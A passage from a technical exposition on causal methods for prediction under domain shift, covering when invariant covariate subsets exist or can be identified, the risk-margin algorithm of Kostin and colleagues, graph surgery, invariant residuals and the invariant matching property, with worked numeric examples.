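Y = aX_1 + X_2 + N_Y, X_3 = Y + X_1 + N_3.

X_1, X_2 and the noise terms are independent and standard normal, and only the coefficient a differs between domains. Suppose that a is 1 in the source domain and 3 in the target domain. The source regressions then have these errors:

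| Covariates | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| X_2 | 2 | 10 |
| X_1 and X_2 | 1 | 5 |
| all three | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The conditional mean of Y given X_2 is X_2 in both domains, because X_1 averages zero. The set {X_2} therefore meets the weaker requirement of an invariant mean, but it predicts worst because its error includes all of aX_1. The causal parents, X_1 and X_2, predict better even though their regression changes between domains. Using all three covariates is best. No domain acts on X_3 directly, so X_3 responds to the new value of Y in the same way as before and reveals part of the change in a. Dropping X_3 as a precaution, because it is an effect of Y, would more than triple the target error.

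We can sometimes remove the direct arrow from E to Y by recording what the domain changes. If the data include each state's income limit for food stamps, and the states' rules differ in nothing else, the graph becomes E → limit → Y, and conditioning on the limit blocks the path. This helps only if the target state's limit is within the range of the source states' limits, or if we trust the model to extrapolate.

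### The domain acts on an unobserved cause

In the graph E → H → Y with H latent, the path from E to Y is inducing because it has no collider and no observed variable between its endpoints. Leaving H out of the graph would give the edge E → Y.

Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a case from medicine. Researchers trained a model on hospital patients with pneumonia to predict who would die, and it learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, because the hospital had tended to send them straight to intensive care. But the model was meant to help decide whom to admit, so it would assess people who were not yet in hospital. In the graph, the admission policy differs between the two settings and acts on intensive care, which affects survival but was not among the model's inputs, so no subset of those inputs has an invariant relation to death. If intensive care were recorded, the risk of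 death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would be stable.

### A cause measured with error

Suppose the domain E shifts X_1, X_1 causes Y, and we record only a noisy measurement W of X_1. The path E → X_1 → Y runs through a latent variable, and conditioning on W does not block it because W is not on the path.

In the mouse example, the drug raises the mean of X_1 from 0 to 2, and Y is X_1 plus noise of variance 1. Let W be X_1 plus measurement noise of variance 0.25. A high reading is partly due to measurement noise, so the source regression shrinks it towards the source mean of 0 and predicts 0.8W. In the target domain, readings should shrink towards 2, and the correct prediction is 0.8W + 0.4. The mean squared error of the source regression therefore rises from 1.2 in the source domain to 1.36 in the target domain. If the measurement noise has variance 1, the error rises from 1.5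 to 2.5.

With the more accurate instrument, {W} is not invariant, but the loss is small. The theorem gives only a yes-or-no result, and the harm from a "no" can range from negligible to enormous. Since most measurements contain some error, exact invariance is probably rarer than the usual graphs imply. For example, household income often comes from a questionnaire, and van der Zander and colleagues point out that people with high incomes may be less willing to report it.

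### A shifted cause that shares a latent confounder with the response

Imagine predicting earnings from years of schooling in two regions, where the target region makes pupils stay at school longer. Family background, which nobody recorded, affects both schooling and earnings. In arbitrary units, let

X_1 = 4E + H + N_1, Y = X_1 + H + N_Y,

where X_1 is schooling, Y is earnings, H is family background, and H, N_1 and N_Y are independent and standard normal. E is 0 in the source region and 1 in the target region.

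Since H and N_1 have the same variance, the best guess of H given X_1 = x is half of x − 4E. The mean of Y given X_1 = x is therefore

x + (x − 4E)/2 = 1.5x − 2E,

which differs between the regions. Without any covariates, the mean of Y is 4E, which differs too. Neither {X_1} nor the empty set is invariant, and there is no other set.

| Covariates | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 22 |
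| X_1 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

The source regression predicts a higher outcome for people with a long education partly because, in the source region, they tend to have a favourable background. In the target region everyone has four more units of schooling because of the law, so the regression predicts 2 too much on average, which adds 4 to the squared error. Predicting the source mean is 4 too low on average, which adds 16. For a shift of c instead of 4, the target errors are 1.5 + c²/4 for the regression on X_1 and 6 + c² for the source mean, so using X_1 is better for every c.

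A predictor can be stable even when no subset of variables is. Using X_1 itself as the prediction for Y gives an error of 2 in both regions, although it is not the regression in either. Some remedies for missing invariance are designed to find such predictors.

The confounder causes this problem only because schooling affects earnings. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) gives an example without such an effect. Doctors want to diagnose lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which is not recorded, causes lung cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, and hospitals differ in their prescription policies. Aspirin is a collider on the path E → aspirin ← smoking → cancer. Aspirin does not affect lung cancer in this graph, so the path is not inducing, and leaving aspirin out is enough to block it. Chest pain must also be left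 out, because both aspirin and cancer affect it. That leaves the empty set, which is invariant but useless for diagnosis because it assigns every patient the same risk. If aspirin did affect lung cancer, even the empty set would not be invariant.

Mogensen and colleagues warn more broadly that methods relying on invariance may have no invariant set to use when there are hidden variables. Their guarantee that such a set exists among the covariates no longer holds in that case, for instance when every observed variable shares an unobserved cause with Y.

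### Sampling that depends on the response and the domain

Let R record whether a person is in the dataset. If both the domain E and the response Y affect R, the graph contains E → R ← Y. Everyone in the data has R = 1, so we have conditioned on this collider before choosing any covariates.

*Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) extends the definition of an inducing path to such data by allowing each collider to be an ancestor of R or of either endpoint. Under this definition, E → R ← Y is an inducing path, and the only set to check becomes the observed ancestors of Y, E and R.

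For example, suppose that at each of two hospitals, 10% of patients with certain covariate values have a disease. The first hospital enrols every patient in its study, so the rate in its data is also 10%. The second enrols every patient with the disease but only one in nine of those without it. Out of every 100 patients with those covariate values, it enrols ten with the disease and ten without, so the rate in its data is 50%. This selection multiplies the odds of disease by nine at every covariate value, so no choice of covariates can remove the difference between the hospitals.

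If both hospitals sampled in the second way, the rates would be inflated but equal, and a source-invariant subset could exist, but it would not be invariant in a target domain of all patients. Selection on a recorded symptom is less harmful than selection on the disease itself, because conditioning on the symptom blocks the path E → R ← symptom ← Y, provided the hospitals do not affect the symptom in some other way.

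### How an added covariate can help or hurt

Adding a covariate to a set can destroy separation, and adding another can restore it. In the graph E → X_2 ← V → Y (used by van der Zander and colleagues with other labels), the empty set separates E from Y, {X_2} does not, and {X_2, V} does.

Recording another variable, by contrast, cannot remove a separating set, since every set that separated before is still available. It can create one. van der Zander and colleagues discuss a graph in which family income affects whether a mother develops diabetes, and the mother's diabetes and her genes both affect her child's risk. The genes also affect the mother's own diabetes. They use the graph to study the effect of education, but we can adapt it by supposing that two districts differ only in family income. If the data contain only the mother's diabetes, the path

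E → income → mother's diabetes ← genes → child's diabetes

is inducing, and no separating set exists. If we record income, it separates on its own. If we record the genes instead, they separate together with the mother's diabetes. The choice may come down to cost, since income requires a questionnaire and the genes require the mothers' genomes.

A similar fix can work in the schooling example. Suppose the law acts through a school-leaving age M that is recorded and varies within each region, for instance between birth years, so that X_1 = M + H + N_1. Then X_1 − M = H + N_1, and the best guess of H is half this difference. The regression of Y on both covariates is 1.5X_1 − 0.5M in both regions, with an error of 1.5 in each. M alone is also invariant, but its error is 6.

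Screening covariates before a search may therefore throw away the only separating sets. If the school-leaving age hardly varies in the source data, it adds almost nothing to predictions there, so a screen based on predictive strength could easily drop it.

### What a search returns

In the schooling example without M, suppose there are two source regions. The law adds nothing to schooling in one and 0.4 in the other, compared with 4 in the target region. A search has two candidates, the empty set and {X_1}, and neither is invariant.

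With 100 people per region, a t-test at the 5% level on the average residuals has only about a 20% chance of rejecting each candidate. In roughly 60% of samples it keeps both, so invariant causal prediction returns their intersection, the empty set. The subset search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues chooses {X_1}, which has a source error of 1.5 and a target error of about 5. In about another fifth of samples, the test rejects only the empty set, and invariant causal prediction returns X_1. It is right that X_1 is a cause, since schooling does affect earnings here, but {X_1} is still not invariant.

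With 2,000 people per region, the test almost always rejects both candidates. Under Mogensen and colleagues' definition, invariant causal prediction then returns the empty set again, but for the opposite reason.

False acceptances are a particular problem for *invariant ancestry search*, which returns the union of all minimal invariant sets. This finds more causes than an intersection does, but the method's guarantee depends on the power of the tests. Mogensen and colleagues, who proposed the method, warn that if the test only just rejects the empty set, the domains probably have a weak effect on Y, and the test is likely to accept other sets that are not invariant. They therefore test the empty set at a much stricter level.

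They tried this on the yeast data, looking for single genes that make the distribution of another gene's activity invariant. Even with a level of 10⁻¹² for the empty set, the held-out deletions confirmed only 7 of the 23 pairs they found, compared with 6 of 8 for invariant causal prediction. A pair counted as confirmed only if deleting the first gene pushed the second into the extreme 1% of its usual range, so some of the other 16 may be real but weak effects. At levels of 10⁻¹⁵ and below, the deletions confirmed more than 80% of the pairs, but at most five pairs remained.

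Larger samples can reveal that no invariant subset exists only if the source domains differ in the relevant way. If both source regions have the same school-leaving law, valid tests will usually accept both candidates at any sample size, and the subset search will choose {X_1}. The method of Magliacane and colleagues should abstain when no separating set exists, as long as its assumptions hold and its test results are correct. If the domain directly affects Y, those assumptions fail, and the method may accept a set that does not separate the two.

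## When an invariant subset exists but the data cannot reveal it

Even when an invariant subset exists, we may be unable to identify it. The search is NP-hard, but unlimited computing power would still leave three obstacles. The available data may fit several causal graphs with different invariant subsets. The source domains may be too similar, or differ in a way that hides a set's instability. And the samples may be too small to distinguish good candidates from bad ones.

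### Two graphs that fit the same data

Suppose we have one labelled source domain, in which X and Y are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and unlabelled data from a target domain, in which X has mean 2 and variance 1. If the domain does not act on Y, two explanations are possible:

- X causes Y. The equation is Y = 0.8X + noise of variance 0.36, and the target domain raises X by 2. Then {X} is invariant, and the correct prediction at X = 2 is 1.6.
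- Y causes X. The equation is X = 0.8Y + noise of variance 0.36, and the target domain adds 2 to it. The distribution of Y stays the same, so the empty set is invariant. A target point with X = 2 corresponds to a source point with X = 0, so the correct prediction is 0.

Both models imply the same joint distribution in the source domain and the same distribution of X in the target domain, so more data of either kind would not favour one model over the other.

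Conditional independence tests cannot determine the causal direction between two variables when only those two are observed. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest using the form of the structural equations instead. If the noise were uniform, for example, a linear regression in the wrong direction would leave residuals that depend on the regressor. But with linear equations and normal noise, the two directions fit the data equally well.

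If the domain may also act on Y, a third explanation is that Y causes X and the mean of Y rises by 2.5. This is label shift, and no subset is invariant. The correct prediction at X = 2 is then 2.5.

| Explanation | Correct prediction at X = 2 | Target error of 0.8X | Target error of always predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y, and X shifts | 1.6 | 0.36 | 3.56 |
| Y causes X, and the equation for X shifts | 0 | 2.92 | 1.00 |
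| Y causes X, and Y shifts | 2.5 | 1.17 | 7.25 |

We therefore cannot even estimate how well a given predictor will do. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) points out that the same source data and target covariates can imply one error under covariate shift and a different error under label shift.

If only the first two explanations are possible, we can hedge by predicting 0.8X − 0.8, which has an error of 1.00 under both. That is much lower than the worst-case error of either source regression, but nearly three times the error we could achieve if we knew the graph.

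Knowing that Y causes X would not be enough to make full use of X. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) notes that if P(X | Y) can change without constraint, source data and target covariates generally do not identify it. For example, the target equation could be X = 2 − 0.8Y + noise, which gives X the same distribution as before but changes the correct prediction at X = 3 from 0.8 to −0.8. The source mean of Y is still the correct prediction if X is ignored, but its error is 1.

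Measuring more variables in more source domains can reveal an invariant subset. For example, Magliacane and colleagues used a second laboratory and an effect of Y to prove that {X_1} is a separating set.

### Source domains that differ too little

A source-invariant set may contain an effect of Y. This effect could respond to Y as before in one possible target domain but not in another. The source data are the same in both cases, so any procedure that uses only source data must give the same answer for both domains and will be wrong for one of them. Kostin and colleagues conclude that we also need to know something about the graph and about what shifts in the target domain. Kühne and colleagues accordingly regard the predictors their search methods find, even with infinite data, as proxies for the stable-blanket predictor.

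Adding source domains can rule out more subsets, but it cannot guarantee that the remaining ones are invariant in the target domain. Zhang and colleagues give an example with the graph X_2 → X_3 → Y → X_4, in which X_1 is a second cause of Y. One source domain has no intervention, another intervenes on X_1, and a third intervenes on X_2. Six of the 16 subsets are invariant across all three domains: {X_1, X_2}, {X_1, X_3}, their union, and each of these three with X_4 added.

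Set all the coefficients and noise variances to 1. The source error is then 2 with {X_1, X_2}, 1 with {X_1, X_3} and 0.5 with {X_1, X_3, X_4}. If a target domain adds 3 to X_3, the error of {X_1, X_2} rises to 11. If it adds 3 to X_4 instead, the error of {X_1, X_3, X_4} rises to 2.75. Only {X_1, X_3} and {X_1, X_2, X_3} are safe against both changes, but choosing the subset with the lowest source error would include X_4.

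Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study linear combinations of covariates instead of subsets. They measure how much the domains differ with a separation parameter γ, which is roughly how far the averages of the unstable covariates move between domains when the stable ones are held fixed. If γ is zero, the invariant part can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data.

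In one of their models, the number of data points per domain at which recovery becomes possible is proportional to

k(d − k) / (mγ²),

where k of the d dimensions are stable and m is the number of domains. Doubling γ cuts the required data to a quarter. Doubling the number of domains without changing γ halves the data needed from each, so the total stays the same. A few very different domains can therefore be worth more than many similar ones.

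The result also requires the domains to differ along every unstable direction. The averages of m domains can differ along at most m − 1 independent directions, so covering ten unstable directions requires at least eleven domains, however large the shifts.

As a practical check, Zhou and colleagues compute each covariate's correlation with Y in every domain, take each covariate's range across domains, and report the median of these ranges. This is easy to compute but misses shifts in means. In the mouse example, the drug adds 3 to X_3 without changing any correlation within a domain, so the check would give zero.

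### Source shifts that cancel

Even when the source domains differ greatly, the data can also fail to reveal that a set is unstable. Suppose Y = X_1 + X_2 + noise, where Y is a mouse's weight gain and X_1 and X_2 are the calories it gets from fat and from carbohydrate, all in standardised units. Every laboratory provides the same average total calories, so if one raises the mean of X_1, it lowers the mean of X_2 by the same amount. Within each laboratory, X_1 and X_2 are independent, and X_1, X_2 and the noise each have variance 1.

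Y then has the same distribution in every laboratory, with variance 3, so the empty set passes every valid test. {X_1, X_2} also passes. {X_1} fails because mice with equal fat intake eat less carbohydrate in some laboratories than in others, and {X_2} fails for the same reason with fat and carbohydrate swapped. If a target laboratory raises X_1 by 3 and leaves X_2 alone, the error of the empty set rises from 3 to 12, while that of {X_1, X_2} stays at 1.

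The example violates both faithfulness and Patel's parent activation condition. Invariant causal prediction would return no causes because the two passing sets share no variables. A search for the lowest source error would correctly choose {X_1, X_2}.

Other cancellations also lead that search to the wrong subset. In the mouse example with X_1 → Y → X_3, suppose a treatment in one source domain raises X_1 by 1 and adds 1/8 to X_3. Y then rises by 1 and X_3 by 9/8. The source regression on X_3 alone is (8/9)X_3, so its prediction also rises by 1. Both {X_1} and {X_3} pass, and the search chooses {X_3} because its error is 0.22, compared with 1 for {X_1}. If the target drug raises X_1 by 2 and adds 3 to X_3, the error of {X_3} becomes 6.20.

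A better test would not help, because P(Y | X_3) is the same in all the source domains. A shift of exactly 1/8 would be a coincidence, but a shift close to 1/8 can cause the same problem. If the treatment adds anything between 0 and 0.25 to X_3, the regressions on X_3 in the two domains differ by at most 0.11. With 100 mice per domain, a test at the 5% level misses a difference of 0.11 about two times in three.

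### Candidates and their risk margins

With finite samples, several subsets may remain possible even if the source domains are diverse. Kostin and colleagues ask how much a few labelled target points help us choose among them. They fit a linear regression to the source data for each candidate subset. The *risk margin* of a candidate is its target error minus that of the best candidate.

The collection could contain every set that passes an invariance test across the source domains. If we know only part of the graph, it could instead contain every maximal set that might be invariant. Even if we know the whole graph, a collection that includes the best predictor for every possible target may be large. For example, if a disease has d symptoms, any of which may shift, each combination of symptoms is the best choice for some target domain.

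The main example of Kostin and colleagues has two causes and two effects:

Y = X_1 + X_2 + noise, X_3 = Y + noise, X_4 = Y + noise.

All the noise terms, including those in X_1 and X_2, have variance 1. Two source domains differ only in the mean of X_1, so the eight sets that contain X_1 all pass. The target domain adds t to the equations for X_1, X_2 and X_3 but leaves the equation for X_4 unchanged. The eight candidates then have these target errors:

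| Covariates | Error for shift t | t = 0 | t = 1.3 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_1 | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.69 | 11.00 |
| X_1, X_2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X_1, X_3 | 0.67 + 0.11t² | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.67 |
| X_1, X_4 | 0.67 + 0.11t² | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1.67 |
| X_1, X_2, X_3 | 0.50 + 0.25t² | 0.50 | 0.92 | 2.75 |
| X_1, X_2, X_4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X_1, X_3, X_4 | 0.40 + 0.04t² | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
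| all four | 0.33 + 0.11t² | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.33 |

Invariant causal prediction returns {X_1}, which is the worst choice at every t. The stable blanket is {X_1, X_2, X_4}, but using all four covariates is better when the shift is small. For t between about 0.97 and 1.58, the best candidate is {X_1, X_3, X_4}, which is not invariant. Leaving out X_2 makes its predictions too low and the shift in X_3 makes them too high, so the errors partly cancel.

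Kostin and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in linear models without latent confounders when the target domain adds a term to the covariates' equations. Except for coincidental parameter values, the error of a separating set stays constant, and the error of every other set grows in proportion to t². Large shifts therefore make it easy to tell stable candidates from unstable ones, but they do not help us choose between two stable candidates, such as {X_1, X_2} and {X_1, X_2, X_4}, whose errors always differ by 0.5.

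### The two-step algorithm

The simplest approach is to choose the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled target points. With K candidates and n_Q target labels, this choice is guaranteed to add at most an error of order √(log K / n_Q). Averaging the candidates with suitable weights reduces this bound to order log K / n_Q. For eight candidates and 100 labels, the bounds are 0.14 and 0.02, ignoring constants.

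The algorithm of Kostin and colleagues uses averaging to discard bad candidates. The full set of covariates is always among the candidates. After splitting the target labels into two halves, it proceeds as follows:

1. Fit a regression to the first half of the target labels alone. Keep the candidates whose predictions are close to those of this regression, with a tolerance of order d/n_Q in mean square, where d is the number of covariates. If none are close, return the target-only regression.
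2. Use the second half to compute a weighted average of the remaining candidates, giving more weight to those that predict the labels well. Discard candidates whose predictions are far from this average, with a tolerance of order log K / n_Q, where K now counts only the candidates that remain. Repeat until no more candidates drop out, then return the average. If a round would discard every candidate, return the one closest to the average.

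The first step protects against *negative transfer*, which means doing worse than if we had ignored the source data. It also shortens the list of subsets, possibly from thousands to a few, before the second step.

### What the algorithm guarantees

The *excess error* of a predictor is its target error minus that of the best linear predictor from all the covariates. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the excess error of their algorithm is at most the smaller of two quantities:

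- a constant times d/n_Q, which is the usual rate for a regression fitted to the target labels alone;
- the excess error of the best candidate, plus the largest margin that the algorithm cannot detect, plus a term of order √(d/n_P) for having only n_P source points.

The algorithm can miss a margin that is at most a constant times the sum of three terms: log K / n_Q, the best candidate's excess error, and the source term. If all the other candidates have margins above this threshold and source data are unlimited, the algorithm does as well as the best candidate. The proof assumes bounded variables and at least on the order of d log d target labels.

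To see why margins of order 1/n_Q are detectable, suppose one candidate is the correct target regression and another predicts δ too high everywhere, so the margin is δ². If the noise has variance σ², the average residual over n_Q labels has standard error σ/√n_Q. We can therefore detect the difference once n_Q is a few times σ²/δ², so halving the margin doubles the number of labels we need.

A regression fitted only to target labels needs about d/ε of them to reach an excess error of ε, where d is the number of covariates. If some candidate already has an excess error of at most ε and the margins are large, about d labels are enough, regardless of ε. With 20 covariates and ε = 0.01, this means about 20 labels instead of 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

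An invariant candidate often fails this condition because it leaves out shifted covariates that are informative in the target domain. In the example, {X_1, X_2, X_4} has an error of 1/2, while the best possible error is 1/3. If the covariates are normal, an ordinary regression matches the invariant candidate with about 16 target labels and does better with more, so the invariant candidate is useful mainly when fewer labels are available.

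In simulations of the example, four target labels were too few to rule out the bad candidates at moderate shifts, and the algorithm's error rose above the stable blanket's. With eight labels, the error was much smaller. At large shifts, the algorithm reached the stable blanket's error of 0.5 with either number of labels, even when it started from all 16 subsets.

### Margins too small to exploit

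Kostin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on excess error for two candidates with a margin of Δ and unlimited source data. If n_Q is below a constant divided by Δ, then for any algorithm there are source and target domains where its excess error is at least Δ/8 with some fixed positive probability. An algorithm that must choose one of the two candidates can choose the worse one.

The upper and lower bounds therefore match for two candidates. With K candidates, the algorithm can exploit margins larger than about log K / n_Q. The lower bound covers only two candidates, however, and Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the log K factor is necessary.

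This limit matters less when the undetectable margin is small, because choosing the wrong candidate increases the error by at most that margin. With 100 labels and noise of variance 1, undetectable margins are on the order of 0.01. The danger is greater with very few labels or none, when even a margin of 5 may go unnoticed.

### Experiments with real data

Kostin and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from the type of light tunnel that Kühne and colleagues used. They predicted one sensor reading from three source domains of 10,000 points each. The candidates were the sets that passed the invariance test. In the target domain, an intervention caused a strong shift. Over 50 runs, each evaluated on 6,000 target points, the pooled source regression had the largest mean absolute error. Anchor regression, which guards against shifts of limited size, had the next largest, followed by regression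 on the set returned by invariant causal prediction. The new algorithm had a low error even with few labels, and with more labels it did better than choosing the single candidate with the lowest error on the labels.

A second experiment used the activity of ten genes in human cells. The source data came from unmodified cells and three experiments that each suppressed one gene. The invariance test rejected all 512 subsets of the nine covariates, which Kostin and colleagues attribute to strong confounding by unobserved genes and possibly nonlinear relations, so they kept all 512 as candidates and used between 5 and 60 target labels. The experiment therefore tests how well the algorithm chooses among many regressions, but not whether invariance helps narrow the choice.

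In a third experiment, Kostin and colleagues predicted the brightness of the tunnel's light source from photographs. The 21 candidates were linear models on features from CLIP, a pretrained image model, fitted with three training methods on every combination of the three source domains. Two of the methods are designed to be robust across domains, but when trained on all three domains they gave nearly the same model as ordinary pooling, partly because the domains were not diverse enough. As the number of target labels grew, only the new algorithm went from matching the best candidate to matching a model fitted to those labels. Choosing the candidate with the lowest error on the target labels sometimes did worse than ignoring the source data.

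The first two experiments favour the method because both use target domains with strong shifts, where the theory predicts the largest gains. In the gene experiment, Kostin and colleagues deliberately picked the domain with the biggest shift. They also set the algorithm's two constants by a rule that worked best in practice but may not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

### Which further data would help

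A second labelled source domain can distinguish the two graphs in the example if it shifts X and does not act directly on Y. If the shift raises X by 1, the mean of Y rises by 0.8 if X causes Y and stays the same if Y causes X. With 25 points per domain, a test at the 5% level has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomly assigning the values of X would also rule out a latent confounder.

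Detecting the cancellation between fat and carbohydrate depends more on what the source domains change than on how many there are. A hundred more laboratories with the same calorie limit would not help. One laboratory that raises X_1 by 1 without lowering X_2 would change the mean of Y by 1, and about 47 mice in each of two laboratories would be enough to detect this change 80% of the time.

Experiments that intervene on the effects of Y are especially useful for prediction. Zhang and colleagues' method does not require interventions on the causes of Y, but the domains must expose any covariate that improves prediction by carrying information about the noise in Y. In the mouse example, an experiment that changed only X_3 would show that both {X_3} and {X_1, X_3} are unstable.

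Source experiments still cannot show that the target domain leaves the equation for Y unchanged, but target labels can, and sometimes very few are enough. In the two-graph example, if only the first two explanations are possible, a single labelled target point identifies the right one 91% of the time, and four points do so 99.6% of the time. But these labels only provide information about their own domain, so a new target domain would need new labels.

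## Ways to predict without an invariant subset

When P(Y | X_S) changes across domains for every S, the domains may still share another property, such as the noise in the response or the way the response produces its effects. Each method below assumes that one such property is stable, uses it to predict Y, and fails if the assumption is false.

### Graph surgery

The predictor that Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria proposed treats the shifted covariates as if somebody had set them from outside. In the lung cancer example, hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin to smokers, smoking is unrecorded, and only the empty set is invariant. Surgery deletes the arrows into aspirin, and in the graph that remains,

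P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) is proportional to P(cancer) P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Neither factor on the right depends on the prescription policy, and we can estimate both from source data.

Suppose that 10% of patients have lung cancer. Pain affects 80% of those with cancer who take no aspirin, 40% of those with cancer who do, and 10% of patients without cancer. For a patient with pain, the graph surgery estimator predicts a 47% risk of lung cancer without aspirin and a 31% risk with it.

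Suppose that half the patients smoke, and that 18% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer. One hospital gives aspirin to 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and another does the reverse. The ordinary conditional probability of cancer for a patient with pain who takes aspirin is then 44% in the first hospital and 13% in the second. The surgery estimate of 31% is the risk in a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking, and it is incorrect for both of these hospitals.

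Surgery can also work when no subset is invariant, not even the empty one. In the schooling example, a law shifts schooling X_1, and unrecorded family background H affects both schooling and earnings Y. Suppose that schooling affects earnings only through a recorded test score M:

X_1 = 4E + H + N_1, M = X_1 + N_M, Y = M + H + N_Y,

where H and all the noise terms are standard normal. Conditioning on X_1 or M opens the path through family background, and omitting both leaves the causal path open. The source regression on both covariates is 0.5X_1 + M, and its error rises from 1.5 in the source region to 5.5 in the target region. Surgery instead averages this regression over the source distribution of X_1, with M held fixed:

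P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x P(x) P(y | x, m).

Since X_1 averages zero in the source region, the prediction is M, and its error is 2 in both regions. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that in graphs of this shape, where the surgery predictor does not depend on the shifted covariate, no continuous function of the covariates has a smaller worst-case squared error.

Their algorithm takes a causal graph that shows where the domain variable E acts:

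1. List the covariates on which E acts. Surgery intervenes on all of them.
2. For each subset of the other covariates, check whether the graph and the source distribution determine the distribution of Y given that subset after the intervention. Also check a variant that intervenes on Y and uses only what its effects reveal.
3. Write each distribution that passes as a formula made of ordinary source distributions, fit these with any suitable method, and compute the error on held-out source data.
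4. Return the formula with the lowest error, or report failure if none passes.

If the graph is correct, every predictor the algorithm returns is stable, and when the algorithm fails to find one, no stable predictor of this kind exists. Regression on an invariant subset is a special case of surgery, so surgery succeeds in strictly more graphs than subset selection. However, the algorithm requires the graph and still searches over subsets.

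Latent confounders are the usual reason for failure. Without the test score, the schooling example has Y = X_1 + H + N_Y. In the source data, schooling has variance 2 and covariance 3 with earnings. A model without confounding, in which each unit of schooling raises earnings by 1.5, can produce the same source distribution. After an intervention on schooling, the correct prediction is X_1 in the true model but 1.5X_1 in the other, and we cannot determine which to use from the source distribution and the graph.

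An effect of the response can help predict the response. Suppose we also record tax payments X_2, which equal Y plus noise of variance 1, and that this relation is the same in every region. The variant in step 2 then uses only P(X_2 | Y) and treats all values of Y as equally likely before we observe X_2. Its prediction for Y is X_2, with an error of 1 in both regions.

The same variant still gives stable predictions when the domain acts directly on Y, but they can be very inaccurate. In the pneumonia example, where a cough is nine times as common among patients with the disease, graph surgery predicts a 90% risk of pneumonia for a coughing patient in every month, while the correct risk is 0.9% in August and 32% in January.

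Subbaswamy and colleagues simulated a linear version of the aspirin graph with ten source domains and varied how strongly smoking affected prescriptions in the test domains. Surgery and the empty set each had a stable error, and surgery's was lower. Ordinary regression was best near the source domains but quickly got worse further away. When they varied the effect of smoking on cancer instead, the empty set's error also became unstable, while surgery's stayed roughly constant.

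### Invariant residuals

Surgery cannot solve the original schooling example because it does not use the differences between source domains. Those differences are informative if the unobserved influences on Y simply add to the effect of the covariates. In that case,

Y = f(X) + U,

where U may depend on X but not on the domain. The residual Y − f(X) then has the same distribution in every domain, even though P(Y | X) does not. Economists use this condition in *instrumental-variable* estimation, with E as the instrument.

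In the schooling example, U is H + N_Y and f(x) = x. Among people with the same schooling, U has a lower mean in the region with the stricter law, but its mean over each whole region is zero. Suppose the law adds 0.4 to schooling in the second of two source regions. Mean schooling and mean earnings both differ by 0.4 between the regions, and dividing one difference by the other gives a slope of 1. The method therefore gives the stable predictor X_1, which has an error of 2 in every region.

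The method also corrects for measurement error. In the mouse example with a noisy reading W of X_1, the residual Y − W contains only the noise in Y and the measurement noise. Using W to predict Y therefore gives an error of 1.25 in both domains, while the source regression's error rises from 1.2 in the source domain to 1.36 in the target domain. If the measurement noise has variance 1, using W gives an error of 2 in both domains, while the source regression's error rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

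When several functions have invariant residuals, we can choose the most accurate one. If we record tax payments X_2 in the schooling example, every predictor bX_1 + cX_2 with b + c = 1 has invariant residuals. The most accurate has b = 1/3 and c = 2/3, with an error of 0.67 in both regions. Ordinary regression on both covariates has an error of 0.60 in the source region and 1.24 in the target region. Choosing c this way assumes that earnings affect tax payments in the same way in both regions.

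The estimates are imprecise when the shifts between source domains are small. With 100 people in each source region, the standard error of the slope is roughly 0.5, so an estimate one standard error too high would be no better than ordinary regression. With 2,000 people per region, the standard error is about 0.11. In a linear model with several covariates, the shifts must also cover as many independent directions as there are coefficients. If only the means shift, three covariates require at least four domains.

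The method fails when the domain directly affects Y, and the resulting error is larger when the shifts are small. If earnings in the second source region are also 0.1 higher for an unrelated reason, the estimated slope is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The target error then rises from 2 to 2.63, even if the target region has no such direct effect.

### The invariant matching property

Sometimes the domain changes the equation for Y itself, as in the linear example of Du and Xiang:

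Y = aX_1 + X_2 + N_Y, X_3 = Y + X_1 + N_3.

The coefficient a is 1 in the source domain and 3 in the target domain. Of the regressions we compared, the one on all three covariates had the lowest target error, 1.5. We can reduce this error because we can determine the new value of a from the unlabelled target data.

The equation for Y gives one estimate of it, aX_1 + X_2. The equation for X_3 gives another, X_3 − X_1. Each has an error variance of 1, and the two errors are independent, so the best prediction is their average:

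regression of Y on all covariates = ½(a − 1)X_1 + ½X_2 + ½X_3.

Substituting the first equation into the second also gives

regression of X_3 on X_1 and X_2 = (a + 1)X_1 + X_2.

Both regressions contain a multiple of aX_1, so we can eliminate it:

regression of Y on all covariates = ½(regression of X_3 on X_1 and X_2) − X_1 + ½X_3.

The coefficients in this last equation do not depend on a. In the target domain, we regress X_3 on X_1 and X_2, which requires no labels, and get 4X_1 + X_2. The prediction is then X_1 + ½X_2 + ½X_3. Its error is 0.5, the lowest possible.

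Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, define the general property for a triple (k, R, S). Here k is a covariate, R is a set of covariates that does not contain k, and S is any set of covariates. The triple satisfies the *invariant matching property* if, in every domain,

(linear regression of Y on X_S) = λ (linear regression of X_k on X_R) + η·X,

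with the same number λ and the same vector η throughout. In the example, k is 3, R is {1, 2} and S is {1, 2, 3}. A similar relation holds with k = 2 and R = {1, 3}, but there is none for k = 1, the covariate whose coefficient changes.

We can learn λ and η from two labelled source domains if the regression of X_k on X_R differs between them. One domain is not enough, because within it that regression is just a linear combination of the covariates.

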